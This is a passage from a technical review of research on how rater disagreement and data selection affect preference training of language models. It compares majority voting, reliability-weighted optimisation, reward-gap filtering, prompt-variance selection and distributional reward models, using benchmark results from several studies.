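More likely, majority voting works badly with a five-point scale and about three raters. If the raters give 1, 4 and 5, no rating is the most common, and the researchers broke ties at random. With two raters, every disagreement is a tie. Majority voting therefore often amounts to picking one rater, which would explain why those two treatments had such similar results. An average uses all three ratings and at least retains their general level.

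Ali and colleagues converted the same five-point ratings to a three-point scale and to a yes-or-no scale without neutral answers. When they kept every rating in each case, toxicity fell by 0.242 with the five-point scale, 0.225 with the three-point scale and 0.198 with the yes-or-no scale. The missing neutral ratings may explain some of the difference between the last two, but the results suggest that the strength of a judgment is worth recording.

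The participants' backgrounds also affected their ratings. Ali and colleagues report that men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did, but this figure is a difference in odds. If 50% of women called a response toxic, 45% of men would. Black participants had 44% higher odds than White participants of rating responses as emotionally aware, and conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals. Politics and ethnicity made no significant difference to toxicity ratings.

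These differences carried over into training to a limited extent. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings, and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants' ratings. All three effects are smaller than the 0.084 difference between keeping every rating and majority voting. GPT-4o-mini scored the models using one definition of each quality, so the scores don't show which model each group would have preferred.

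### What dataset builders remove

Dataset builders often filter preference data by rater agreement before training, as they did for HelpSteer2, HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference. The filtered data has a higher kappa, but this doesn't show that filtering improves the trained model.

One of the two filters behind HelpSteer2-Preference limits how far apart the judgments can be, which mainly excludes pairs with strong opposing views, such as votes of −3, 3 and 3. The other excludes pairs whose average is near zero, which are mainly near-ties. A developer might reasonably drop near-ties because they provide little information about which response is better, but still want to keep a record of divided opinion.

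The training experiments don't test these filters separately. A pair on which 22 people split 11–11 would fall into Gooding and Mansoor's lowest-agreement set whether the voters were indifferent or held strong opposing views. Shen and colleagues found that, on a benchmark of several reward-model tasks, training on more examples from the same dataset often didn't help and sometimes hurt, which suggests that losing some pairs may do little harm. A filter's effect on the mix of topics and raters may matter more than the number of pairs it removes.

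### Estimating each rater's reliability

Instead of counting every vote equally, a developer can try to work out whose votes to trust. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, do this with a method named Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO). They assume that each pair has a true answer, which is A, B or a tie, and estimate the true answers and the raters' reliability together:

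1. Convert each rater's judgment into a vote for A, a vote for B or a tie.
2. Using provisional estimates of the true answers, calculate how often each rater gives each vote when the true answer is A, when it's B and when it's a tie.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability of each true answer for every pair.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimates settle.
5. Give each rater a reliability score, which is the average of their three rates of matching the true answer.
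6. Drop pairs whose most likely true answer is a tie.

In the third step, the probability that pair $i$ has true answer $t$ is

$$\gamma_{it} \;\propto\; \pi_t \prod_{j} C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_{ij}}$$

where $\pi_t$ is how common that answer is across the dataset, $y_{ij}$ is rater $j$'s vote and $C^{(j)}_{t,y}$ is how often rater $j$ votes $y$ when the truth is $t$.

Suppose two good raters vote for the true winner 80% of the time and the true loser 10% of the time, while three poor raters do so 50% and 30% of the time. If the good raters choose A and the poor ones choose B, a simple vote goes to B by 3–2. If A and B are equally common winners, the evidence favours A over B by

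$$\left(\frac{0.8}{0.1}\right)^2 \times \left(\frac{0.3}{0.5}\right)^3 \approx 14 \text{ to } 1$$

RGPO would then record A as the winner, unless a tie was more likely still.

Scoring raters this way works well if disagreement comes from carelessness or lack of skill. But a rater who carefully and consistently prefers short answers will also get a low score if most others prefer long ones. Huang and colleagues say the true preference is only a statistical summary and isn't meant to impose a single correct answer, but their score still treats a firm minority view like an error.

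The scores also depend on how much data each rater provided. In MultiPref, the 227 raters had an average score of 0.646, and most of those below 0.4 had judged very few pairs. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its raters, so Huang and colleagues treated the judgments at the same position in each example's list as one rater's. These scores ranged from 0.479 to 0.699, but each position may combine the judgments of many people.

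Finally, RGPO gives contested pairs less weight in training. It leaves out tie votes, weights the remaining votes by reliability and calculates the share $P$ that favours A. It then measures agreement with

$$s = 1 + P\log_2 P + (1-P)\log_2(1-P)$$

which is 0 for an even split and 1 for a unanimous vote. The loss for the pair is multiplied by

$$\tilde{s} = \tfrac12\left[\tanh\!\left(\frac{s}{\lambda}\right)+1\right]$$

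where $\lambda$ sets how steeply the weight rises and is 1 by default. Huang and colleagues describe contested pairs as getting a minimal weight, but this formula never goes below 0.5. With four equally reliable raters, a pair gets a weight of 0.50 after a 2–2 vote, 0.59 after 3–1 and 0.88 after 4–0. An evenly split pair therefore still has more than half the influence of a unanimous one, unless RGPO has already dropped it as a tie.

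### Effects on instruction-following

Huang and colleagues tested RGPO on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks that measure how well a model responds to users' requests. An LLM judge compares the model's answers with those of an older GPT-4 model, and the score is the share of comparisons the tested model wins. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 requests and Arena-Hard has 500 harder ones. The AlpacaEval figures below correct for the judge's preference for long answers.

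The researchers trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on helpfulness judgments from MultiPref and on a version of HelpSteer2 that includes the contested pairs missing from its original release. For ordinary DPO, they used the majority label and dropped pairs with tied votes.

| Model and data | Benchmark | Before training | DPO | DPO with RGPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MultiPref | AlpacaEval 2 | 30.3% | 35.6% | 38.3% |
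| Llama, MultiPref | Arena-Hard | 36.9% | 43.7% | 46.6% |
| Llama, HelpSteer2 | AlpacaEval 2 | 30.3% | 28.8% | 31.8% |
| Llama, HelpSteer2 | Arena-Hard | 36.9% | 35.0% | 36.7% |
| Qwen, MultiPref | AlpacaEval 2 | 49.1% | 50.8% | 52.0% |
| Qwen, MultiPref | Arena-Hard | 74.4% | 78.2% | 77.1% |
| Qwen, HelpSteer2 | AlpacaEval 2 | 49.1% | 44.3% | 46.4% |
| Qwen, HelpSteer2 | Arena-Hard | 74.4% | 74.8% | 76.9% |

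RGPO usually improved on DPO by one to three percentage points. Huang and colleagues also combined it with two DPO variants, SimPO and IPO. RGPO raised the corrected AlpacaEval score in all 12 combinations of method, model and dataset, and eight of those gains were significant. It raised the Arena-Hard score in ten combinations, and four of those gains were significant.

RGPO's largest gains came with SimPO, which lacks the reference model that DPO uses to keep the trained model close to its starting point. On HelpSteer2, ordinary SimPO training cut Llama's Arena-Hard score from 36.9% to 6.1%, while with RGPO the score was 26.1%. That is a large improvement over a failed training run, but the model still scored lower than before training.

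The amount of disagreement can't fully explain why ordinary DPO on HelpSteer2 left Llama slightly worse at following instructions on both benchmarks. DPO improved the same model when it was trained on MultiPref, where Zhang and colleagues had found a higher share of contested pairs (39%, compared with 24% in HelpSteer2). The prompts and responses also differ between the datasets, and Llama 3 may learn little from responses written by weaker models.

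Huang and colleagues tested the parts of RGPO separately for Llama with DPO on MultiPref.

| Version | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Lower weight for contested pairs only | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| Reliability estimation only | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Both | 38.3% | 46.6% |
| DPO without low-confidence votes | 36.1% | 45.2% |

Giving contested pairs less weight made no clear difference by itself. Stricter weights equal to $s$, which gave evenly split pairs zero weight, also failed to help. Combined with reliability estimation, they produced an AlpacaEval score of 35.5%, the same as ordinary DPO. But these weights are lower overall, so the model may simply have learned less.

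Most of the gain came from the reliability estimation, which can pick a different winner from the majority vote and classifies far more pairs as ties. In MultiPref, RGPO dropped 29% of pairs, leaving 7,424 for training, while simple voting dropped 12%, leaving 9,177. RGPO's 19% reduction in training time closely matches the reduction in pairs, since it trained on 19% fewer than simple voting left, though Huang and colleagues present the shorter time as a benefit of focusing on better data.

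In the low-confidence comparison, the researchers removed only the votes that raters had marked as guesses or as not confident, which were 4% of all votes. RGPO removed far more data, so its better result could come from how much it removed as well as what it removed. Given what Wang, Raeissi and colleagues found with random samples, the obvious missing test is to drop the same number of pairs at random. Another is to drop the pairs with the closest votes, without estimating reliability.

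The results also vary with small changes to the method. Huang and colleagues tried six values of $\lambda$, and the AlpacaEval score ranged from 36.1% to 39.1% with no steady trend. This range is about as large as RGPO's advantage over DPO. The highest score came at $\lambda = 3$, which makes the weights almost equal (0.50 for an even split and 0.66 for a unanimous vote). The paper lists a single random seed for training, so it's hard to tell how much the scores would vary between repeated runs.

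### Comparing the outcomes

The experiments disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they tested different choices and measured different outcomes.

| Task | What the experiment compared | Outcome | Equal-sized sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing Reddit posts | High, low and mixed agreement | Reward-model accuracy and summary quality | Yes |
| Detecting sexism | High-agreement and random posts | Match with human labels | Yes, in the main test of filtering |
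| Scoring preference pairs | Original and randomly flipped labels | Reward-model accuracy and confidence | Yes |
| Answering prompts about gender | Five ways of combining ratings | Toxicity | No |
| Answering general requests | Majority labels and RGPO | Instruction-following | No |

Only the experiments with RGPO measure instruction-following directly. They modestly support handling contested pairs differently from other pairs, but can't show whether the benefit comes from removing them, correcting their labels or training on fewer examples.

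The summary experiment applies partly to instruction-following, since summarizing a post is one kind of instruction and relevance is part of doing it well. But a reward model's accuracy doesn't determine how well the language model will perform after training. Training with the fairly accurate reward model from Gooding and Mansoor's highest-agreement set did not improve two of the three ROUGE scores.

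Lower toxicity can come with worse instruction-following. A model that refuses every request has a toxicity score near zero and follows no instructions. Ali and colleagues collected helpfulness ratings but trained and tested the five treatments only on toxicity. They did give the trained models 1,000 multiple-choice general-knowledge questions. Averaged over the seven models, accuracy was nearly unchanged after training on every rating and about one percentage point lower after training on majority or full-agreement labels. These differences were small and varied widely between models, and multiple-choice accuracy is weak evidence of whether a chatbot gives people the answer they asked for.

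## Training experiments that sort examples by model scores

Sorting examples by rater agreement requires several human judgments per example, but most preference datasets have only one. To find doubtful pairs in these datasets, researchers usually have a model score the responses instead. If a reward model gives two responses nearly the same score, researchers may assume that people would disagree about the pair, or that it is hard to learn from. Their experiments seem to conflict, since most favour pairs with large reward gaps but one favours pairs with small gaps.

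### What the scores measure

Researchers calculate the gap in different ways, which causes part of the confusion. Suppose a dataset records response A as the winner over response B. A model might score A 3 points above B, level with B or 3 points below B. Three common selection rules would rank these three cases as follows.

| Gap in favour of the recorded winner | Loss on the pair | Largest gap, ignoring sign | Lowest loss | Smallest gap, counting sign |
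|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | 0.05 | Joint first | First | Last |
| 0 | 0.69 | Last | Second | Second |
| −3 | 3.05 | Joint first | Last | First |

The pair with a gap of 0 is the closest match to a near-tie or an evenly split vote. When the gap is −3, the model's scores strongly contradict the label. The rater may have made a mistake or held a minority view, or the model may be wrong.

A model can also struggle with a pair on which people would all agree. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, give the example of a prompt that asks for the sum of 62,944,725 and 438,869,736,559,012. Only one of the two responses is correct, so anyone with a calculator would choose it, but the pair was close to the limit of what a 7-billion-parameter model could usefully learn from.

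Lin and colleagues tested how well reward gaps predict agreement. They took the 512 HH pairs that GPT-4 had judged twelve times each and sorted them into five equal groups by the size of the gap. GPT-4 gave the same verdict all twelve times on just over 50% of pairs in the group with the largest gaps, compared with just under 40% in the group with the smallest gaps. In the smallest-gap group, nearly 40% of pairs had splits between 6–6 and 9–3.

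That relationship is weak. Each group had only about 102 pairs, so a difference of about 10 percentage points could be due to chance, although Lin and colleagues describe a clear trend across all five groups. Repeated runs also measure GPT-4's own randomness, so if people were evenly divided on a question but GPT-4 always took the same side, the result would be 12–0.

The gap predicted much better whether GPT-4 agreed with the dataset's label. GPT-4 agreed on 83% of the pairs with the largest gaps but on less than half of those with the smallest. We'd expect this if people were evenly divided on the small-gap pairs, since one rater's label would then be effectively random. But GPT-4 may also have different standards from the HH raters, and only more human votes could distinguish these explanations.

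### Keeping pairs with large reward gaps

Lin and colleagues trained a reward model on about 120,000 HH pairs and had it score the same pairs. They kept between 40% and 90% of them, choosing those with the largest gaps between the two responses' scores, whichever response scored higher. They trained a new reward model on each subset and used it to train a language model by reinforcement learning. For comparison, they repeated this with random subsets of the same sizes.

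GPT-4 compared each language model's answers to 512 test prompts with the winning responses in the dataset. The table shows how often each model won and, in brackets, the share of pairs kept.

| Model and training method | Before training | All pairs | Best random subset | Best large-gap subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B, reinforcement learning | 44.1% | 64.8% | 61.5% (70%) | 69.9% (40%) |
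| Llama 2 7B, reinforcement learning | 53.1% | 80.1% | 80.5% (40%) | 89.8% (60%) |
| Mistral 7B, reinforcement learning | 47.1% | 64.3% | 68.8% (60%) | 75.0% (50%) |
| Llama 2 7B, DPO | 53.1% | 66.8% | 62.2% (90%) | 73.6% (60%) |

The large-gap subsets beat the random ones by 6 to 11 points. These are the best results from several subset sizes, which gives both kinds of subset an advantage over the single run on all pairs. Mistral's best random subset beat the full dataset by 4.5 points even though random selection doesn't improve the pairs on average, so the scores probably vary by several points between runs. But large-gap subsets beat random ones at nearly every size, which is hard to explain by chance.

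Performance usually peaked when Lin and colleagues kept 50–60% of the data. They suggest that when they kept less, the remaining pairs reflected such similar preferences that the reward model learned an oversimplified version of what people want.

The reward models trained on filtered data were about as accurate on test pairs as those trained on random subsets, but they were more confident. Filtering raised what Lin and colleagues call calibrated accuracy, the average probability the reward model gives to the winning response.

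Greater confidence may still explain some of the improvement. A confident reward model gives responses very different scores, and Razin and colleagues found that higher reward variance speeds up reinforcement learning. The language models may therefore have improved more in the same amount of training. This can't be the whole explanation, because filtering also helped DPO, which has no separate reward model.

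Lin and colleagues also trained reward models on the pairs with the smallest gaps, and these models were less than 50% accurate. Training on random labels should give about 50%, so the lower accuracy suggests that many of the labels went against the general pattern in the data. This is consistent with GPT-4 disagreeing with more than half of the labels in the smallest-gap group.

### Letting a weaker model label the pairs

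In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) used a small model both to choose pairs and to label them. They trained the small model on human labels for part of the HH data and had it score the responses in the rest. The higher-scoring response in each pair became the winner, and the score difference served as the model's confidence. They then used DPO to train a larger model on the most confident pairs. The small and larger models had 125 million and 1.3 billion parameters in one setup, and 0.5 billion and 7 billion in the other.

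On the harmlessness data and the combined dataset, results improved steadily as Afzali and colleagues kept fewer, higher-confidence pairs. On the helpfulness data the trend was less regular, but the 30% of pairs with the highest confidence gave the best result by a clear margin. Training on these subsets beat training on the original human labels for all the same pairs.

This experiment changed the labels as well as the choice of pairs. On the harmlessness and combined data, the small model's labels worked better than the human ones even without filtering. A model this small is unlikely to judge responses better than a careful person, but it applies one rule to every pair, so its labels can average out errors in individual votes. They also remove minority opinions, because the model's label replaces a rater's vote whenever the two differ.

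Afzali and colleagues then developed a version that keeps every pair and multiplies its loss by $2p-1$, where $p$ is the probability the small model gives to its chosen winner. A pair with a predicted 60–40 split gets a weight of 0.2, and one with a 90–10 split gets 0.8. This reduces the weight of doubtful pairs much more than RGPO, whose weights never fall below 0.5. Afzali and colleagues report that their weighted method needed human labels for only 20% of the data to beat ordinary DPO with human labels for all of it.

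These results come from single training runs, and no person judged the answers. The experiments measured how often a separate reward model scored the trained model's answer above the answer from its starting point. The starting points also differed, because the researchers had first trained each one on the responses that its own set of labels marked as winners. The reward model may also favour a language model that learned from another model's labels, because the reward model and the labelling model can share biases.

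### Dropping pairs with high validation loss

Gao and colleagues argue that some pairs hurt training because they are too difficult for the model. To measure difficulty, they split a dataset in half, train a model on one half with DPO and calculate its loss on each pair in the other half. They then swap the halves and do the same. They use three different splits, so each pair's validation loss is averaged over three models that never trained on it. A loss above 0.69 means the model prefers the losing response.

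They first tested whether difficulty was a stable property of a pair. For 300 pairs from UltraFeedback, they recorded how many training steps four models took to learn the correct order of the responses, with ten runs per model. The order in which the models learned the pairs was similar across runs and models, and its correlation with the order by validation loss was at least 0.92. Models therefore tend to find the same pairs difficult, but this doesn't show that people would too, because models trained on the same dataset can make the same mistakes.

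In the main experiment, Gao and colleagues trained four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on two datasets, using three random seeds. They presented the pairs in random order, from easy to difficult, or in random order after removing the most difficult 40–50%. Training on the difficult pairs lowered the win rate on UltraFeedback by 9.4% on average. Models trained only on the easier pairs did about equally well in either order, so the benefit came from leaving out difficult pairs, not from the order. These tests used a reward model to determine which answers won.

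Gao and colleagues also used standard benchmarks to test models trained on the easier half of UltraFeedback, a method they call Selective DPO. The AlpacaEval scores below correct for length.

| Starting model | Benchmark | Before training | DPO on all pairs | Selective DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | AlpacaEval 2 | 8.4% | 15.1% | 27.1% |
| Mistral 7B | Arena-Hard | 1.3% | 10.4% | 17.0% |
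| Llama 3 8B | AlpacaEval 2 | 6.2% | 18.2% | 24.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | Arena-Hard | 3.3% | 15.9% | 24.1% |

These gains are large, but they may not come entirely from the choice of pairs, because the scores for ordinary DPO are from an earlier paper that may have used different training settings. The comparison in the main experiment is fairer because Gao and colleagues tuned the learning rate for ordinary DPO and then used the same rate for the easier pairs.

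However, all four models scored lower on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, after Selective DPO than after ordinary DPO. Mistral lost by far the most, scoring 40.7% before preference training, 30.4% after ordinary DPO and 14.5% after Selective DPO. Part of Mistral's drop was due to formatting, since it often gave the right answer in a conversational style that the test marked as wrong. Gao and colleagues also blame the removal of difficult pairs, many of which involved mathematics. Keeping the easiest 60% of pairs instead of 50% raised Mistral's score to 28.6%.

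### Difficult pairs and bad labels

Difficult pairs could hurt training simply because their labels are wrong. To test this, Gao and colleagues swapped the winner and loser in the most difficult 40% of pairs in one dataset. Performance still fell when the model reached those pairs, so the researchers concluded that label errors weren't the main cause.

This test can rule out only that most of the difficult pairs are mislabeled. If 30% of them had the wrong label, swapping every label would leave 70% wrong. If a pair is a near-tie, both labels are equally arbitrary, so swapping them should make no difference. So the result is what we'd expect if many of the difficult pairs were contested.

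Gao and colleagues describe two of the three most difficult pairs in the same dataset as mislabelled. In one, the user asked for punctuation in a short line about a ferry trip. Both responses added it, but the winning one went on to describe fjords and glaciers at length. Pairs around the 60th percentile, where performance began to fall, had correct labels but required arithmetic or translation from Japanese to Filipino. The researchers show only three pairs from each level, but these suggest that a high loss can have several causes.

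Model size also affected which pairs were useful. Gao and colleagues trained Qwen models on the pairs in one dataset from easiest to hardest, with ten runs per model. The 3-billion-parameter model performed best after the easiest 64% of pairs, the 7-billion model after 71% and the 14-billion model after 81%. They found these peaks by fitting a parabola to the results, so the percentages are approximate.

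Disagreement among raters can't fully explain this pattern, because people's opinions about a pair don't change when a developer trains a larger model. The larger models could probably do more of the arithmetic and translation, although they may also have been less affected by bad labels. Developers therefore have a reason to be careful about permanently deleting pairs that are difficult for a small model.

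### Keeping pairs with small DPO gaps

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) recommend the opposite in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*. They calculated the reward gap with a public version of Llama 3 already trained with DPO, and kept the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps. They argue that a small gap produces a large update during training, so the model has more to learn from the pair.

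A weakness of that argument is that the size of the update depends on the gap in the model being trained, but Qi and colleagues measured the gap in a different model. Every gap in the model being trained starts at zero, so this part of the formula initially gives all pairs the same weight.

Qi and colleagues also count the sign of the gap, so they first select the pairs where the scoring model most strongly prefers the losing response. If the model disagrees with more than 10% of the labels, it will prefer the losing response in every selected pair. They describe negative gaps as undesirable and leave them out of their theoretical argument, but their rule selects those pairs first.

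The results were still better than with a random 10%. Qi and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter reward model and tested it on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter language model with DPO and tested it on AlpacaEval 2, again correcting for length.

| Dataset | Test | Smallest-gap 10% | Random 10% | All pairs |
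|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | RewardBench | 70.6% | 68.8% | 70.1% |
| Skywork | RewardBench | 75.9% | 71.9% | 78.1% |
| UltraFeedback | RewardBench | 73.3% | 70.2% | 73.9% |
| RLHFlow | RewardBench | 75.2% | 73.9% | 75.6% |
| HH | RewardBench | 70.5% | 68.0% | 71.1% |
| SHP | AlpacaEval 2 | 17.9% | 16.6% | 17.8% |
| Skywork | AlpacaEval 2 | 20.6% | 19.6% | 18.1% |
| UltraFeedback | AlpacaEval 2 | 18.4% | 17.5% | 18.4% |
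| RLHFlow | AlpacaEval 2 | 19.9% | 18.6% | 18.7% |

Small-gap pairs beat random pairs by 1 to 4 points for reward models but only about 1 point for instruction-following. On AlpacaEval's 805 requests, a win rate near 18% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so none of the individual differences is convincing. But the small-gap pairs did better on all four datasets, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

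The comparison with the full dataset is weaker evidence for the method. On Skywork, even training on a random 10% of the pairs beat training on all of them by 1.5 points on AlpacaEval. Training on all the pairs may have overtrained this model, in which case almost any smaller set would have helped. Reward models trained on the small-gap pairs beat those trained on the full dataset for only one of the five datasets.

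The reward models trained on small-gap pairs did best on RewardBench's difficult chat comparisons. With Skywork data, they scored 77.9% on these, compared with 68.9% after training on all pairs. This result supports Gooding and Mansoor's suggestion that harder pairs could teach a reward model finer distinctions. But accuracy on the reasoning comparisons was only 61.4%, compared with 83.5% after training on all pairs.

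Length accounts for some of the effect. The DPO gap is a sum over tokens, so long responses tend to produce more extreme gaps, and the pairs selected from Skywork were longer than average. Training on the longest 10% of pairs gave a RewardBench score of 73.0%, compared with 71.9% for the random set and 75.9% for the small-gap set.

### Why the results conflict

Gao and colleagues drop the pairs with the highest loss, which are also the pairs with the smallest signed gaps. If both groups had calculated the gap with the same model, Qi and colleagues would have kept exactly the pairs that Gao and colleagues drop first.

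Differences in data can't fully explain the conflict, because both groups used UltraFeedback, and Lin and colleagues and Qi and colleagues both used HH. Model size can't fully explain it either, since most of the trained models in the main comparisons had between 7 and 9 billion parameters.

The amount of data may matter more. Qi and colleagues tested a version of Selective DPO, which did worse than random selection on UltraFeedback, scoring 16.7% on AlpacaEval against 17.5%. But they kept only 10% of the pairs, while Gao and colleagues recommend 50% for this dataset and warn that very small sets contain only the simplest examples. Qi and colleagues also describe the method as choosing pairs by "policy margin" and the uncertainty of a reward model, whereas Gao and colleagues use validation loss. The test is therefore not a reliable comparison of the two methods.

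The most plausible explanation is that the gaps came from different kinds of models. Each one gives a small gap a different meaning:

| Experiment | Model that calculates the gap | What a small or negative gap may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | A reward model trained on the same pairs | The model couldn't separate the responses even after seeing the label |
| Gao and colleagues | Copies of the starting model, trained on the other half of the dataset | The label doesn't fit the rest of the data, or the pair needs a skill the model lacks |
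| Qi and colleagues | A public model trained separately | The public model's preferences differ from those in the dataset |

In the first two cases, the model may have little to learn. In the third, the labels could still follow a clear pattern that the public model hadn't learned. For example, if the public model gives elaborate answers higher scores but the raters preferred direct ones, the pairs where a direct answer won would have the smallest gaps. Those pairs would be informative and perhaps not contested at all. This could explain why small-gap pairs from HH ruined the reward models of Lin and colleagues but worked reasonably well for Qi and colleagues.

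A good test would apply all three scores to the same dataset and train the same model on equal numbers of small-gap, large-gap and random pairs, with several runs of each. Collecting ten or more human votes on a sample of the pairs would show which score, if any, identifies contested examples. Until then, the evidence is stronger for dropping small-gap pairs than for keeping only them, because dropping them had larger effects on instruction-following and Gao and colleagues repeated their main comparison with three seeds.

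### Choosing prompts by response variance

A developer can also choose prompts before anyone compares the responses, which avoids paying for votes on prompts that won't be useful. Guo and colleagues selected prompts by preference variance (PVar), which is high when a reward model predicts clear winners among a model's own answers. They calculated it from five answers to each prompt and paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one for training.

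They then trained models with DPO on the half of the prompts with the highest variance, the half with the lowest and a random half. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Model and source of prompts | Highest variance | Random | Lowest variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, UltraFeedback | 36.2% | 34.9% | 34.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Chatbot Arena | 36.2% | 33.6% | 32.9% |
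| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 31.2% | 31.0% | 30.1% |
| Mistral 7B, Chatbot Arena | 32.5% | 29.1% | 28.2% |

The high-variance half beat the random half by 1.9 points on average, and by 1.7 points on Arena-Hard. Guo and colleagues give a standard error of 1–2 points for each score and report no repeated training runs, so a difference such as 36.2% against 34.9% is weak evidence by itself. But the high-variance half scored higher in all eight comparisons, and it also did best when the researchers changed $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.01.

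Llama scored 24.8% before this training. The lowest-variance half of UltraFeedback prompts still raised its score by 10 points, compared with 11.4 for the highest-variance half. This fits the earlier point that low variance doesn't guarantee small updates when every pair has a hard label.

Prompts with high variance also tend to produce pairs with large reward gaps, because their best and worst answers are further apart, so the result agrees with the large-gap results of Lin and colleagues. To see whether variance adds anything, Guo and colleagues compared it with choosing prompts by the largest gap between any two answers. Variance did better in all six tests, by 0.4 to 2.1 points on the length-corrected measure. Its advantage was greatest with the middle-sized reward model, although they say it was greatest with the smallest and least reliable one.

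*AIR*, which measured the variance of the reward scores, found low-variance instructions better. Score variance and PVar can rank the same prompts in opposite orders. Suppose five answers to one prompt score 0, 3, 6, 9 and 12, while four answers to another score 0 and the fifth, which is broken, scores −20. The first prompt has a score variance of 18 and a PVar of about 0.23, while the second has a score variance of 64 and a PVar of about 0.10. PVar is lower for the second prompt because it depends on the predicted chance of winning, which can't go above 100% however bad the broken answer is. A filter for high score variance would therefore favour prompts that occasionally produce a terrible answer, while high PVar requires clear differences among most of the answers. This may explain some of the conflict between the two studies, though they also differed in other ways.

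### The top 10% of UltraFeedback

Guo and colleagues' best-known result comes from a separate experiment that used the original UltraFeedback pairs instead of new ones. Training Llama on the 10% of prompts with the highest PVar gave a length-corrected AlpacaEval score of 34.3%, compared with 32.5% for the full dataset. On Arena-Hard, the scores were 30.3% and 28.8%.

The paper describes these pairs as human-annotated, but *HelpSteer3-Preference* notes that GPT-4 produced UltraFeedback's labels. Qi and colleagues also list the dataset as synthetic and explain that an automatic system scored several responses to each prompt, with the highest and lowest becoming the winner and loser. The experiment therefore can't show how to make the best use of human raters' time. The same limit applies to the UltraFeedback results of Gao and colleagues and of Qi and colleagues, although the HH experiments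 started from human judgments.

The variance measure also didn't describe the responses used in training, because Guo and colleagues calculated it from Llama's own answers but took the responses in the training pairs from UltraFeedback. A prompt with high variance could still have two nearly equal responses in its training pair.

Finally, the comparison doesn't include a model trained on a random 10% of the data, so the 1.8-point gain could come from choosing better prompts or simply from training less. Both models made two passes over their data, which gave the full-dataset model about ten times as many training steps. Its score had stopped improving by the time it had seen 64% of the data, and Qi and colleagues found that training on a random 10% of a dataset could beat training on all of it.

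## Training methods that keep the disagreement

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues checked reward gaps against individual raters' votes and found that a small gap did not mark the pairs on which people disagreed, although researchers who filter pairs by reward gap often assume it does. They trained reward models based on Llama 3 8B on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, using either the majority label for each pair or every vote as a separate training example. The table shows the average probability each model gave to the response it preferred.

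| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all votes | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rater opposed the majority's choice | 0.786 | 0.669 | 0.751 | 0.718 |
| Most raters called a tie | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.673 | 0.631 |
| Contested | 0.798 | 0.663 | 0.722 | 0.678 |
| Contested, with strong preferences on both sides | 0.820 | 0.690 | 0.731 | 0.694 |

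On MultiPref, the model trained on majority labels was as confident about contested pairs as about agreed ones. Training on all votes made it less confident about both, but its confidence was still nearly the same for the two groups (0.663 and 0.669). In theory, the loss on all votes has a finite optimum, so a 60–40 pair should end up with a small gap between its two responses. But the model can only learn this if it can predict from the text which pairs raters will disagree on. If it can't, it has to fit the average pair, which would explain why its confidence fell on both groups.

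The models were clearly less confident about ties. A small gap therefore seems to indicate a near-tie and not a divided opinion.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the gap as a detector of disagreement, using AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen contested pair above a randomly chosen uncontested one. Guessing gives 0.5. Treating small gaps as a sign of disagreement gave 0.458 on MultiPref and 0.482 on HelpSteer2 with majority labels. Both figures are close to guessing, and the MultiPref figure has a standard error of about 0.04 because the test set had only 74 pairs with strong preferences on both sides.

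### Predicting a mean and a variance

Zhang and colleagues then trained a reward model that outputs two numbers for each response, a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$. It treats the reward as a draw from a normal distribution (a bell curve), where $\sigma$ represents how widely raters' opinions of the response spread. The difference between two rewards also follows a normal distribution:

$$r_A - r_B \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_A-\mu_B,\;\; \sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B\big)$$

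The correlation $\rho$ reflects that a rater who likes one of two similar responses will probably like the other. During training, the researchers set $\rho$ to the share of raters who called the pair a tie, multiplied by a tuned constant between 0 and 1.

The next step converts the difference into the raters' labels. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 means A is slightly better, and one above 1.5 means A is significantly better. The corresponding negative ranges favour B. The area under the curve in each range is the predicted share of raters who would choose that label, and training brings these shares closer to the actual ones.

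Suppose two responses have equal means and $\rho$ is zero. The predicted shares, rounded, depend heavily on $\sigma$:

| $\sigma$ of each response | B significantly better | B slightly better | Tie | A slightly better | A significantly better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0% | 12% | 76% | 12% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 24% | 17% | 19% | 17% | 24% |

The first row describes a near-tie and the second a divided opinion. A Bradley–Terry model would predict 50% for A in both cases.

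To find contested pairs, Zhang and colleagues calculated $|\mu_A-\mu_B| - \lambda(\sigma_A+\sigma_B)$, with $\lambda$ tuned on separate data. A low value means the average scores are close compared with the spread of opinion. For HelpSteer2, they also trained a model to predict how many raters would give a response each score from 1 to 5, and looked for responses likely to receive scores at both extremes. Accuracy in the table is how often a model favoured the response a rater chose.

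| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
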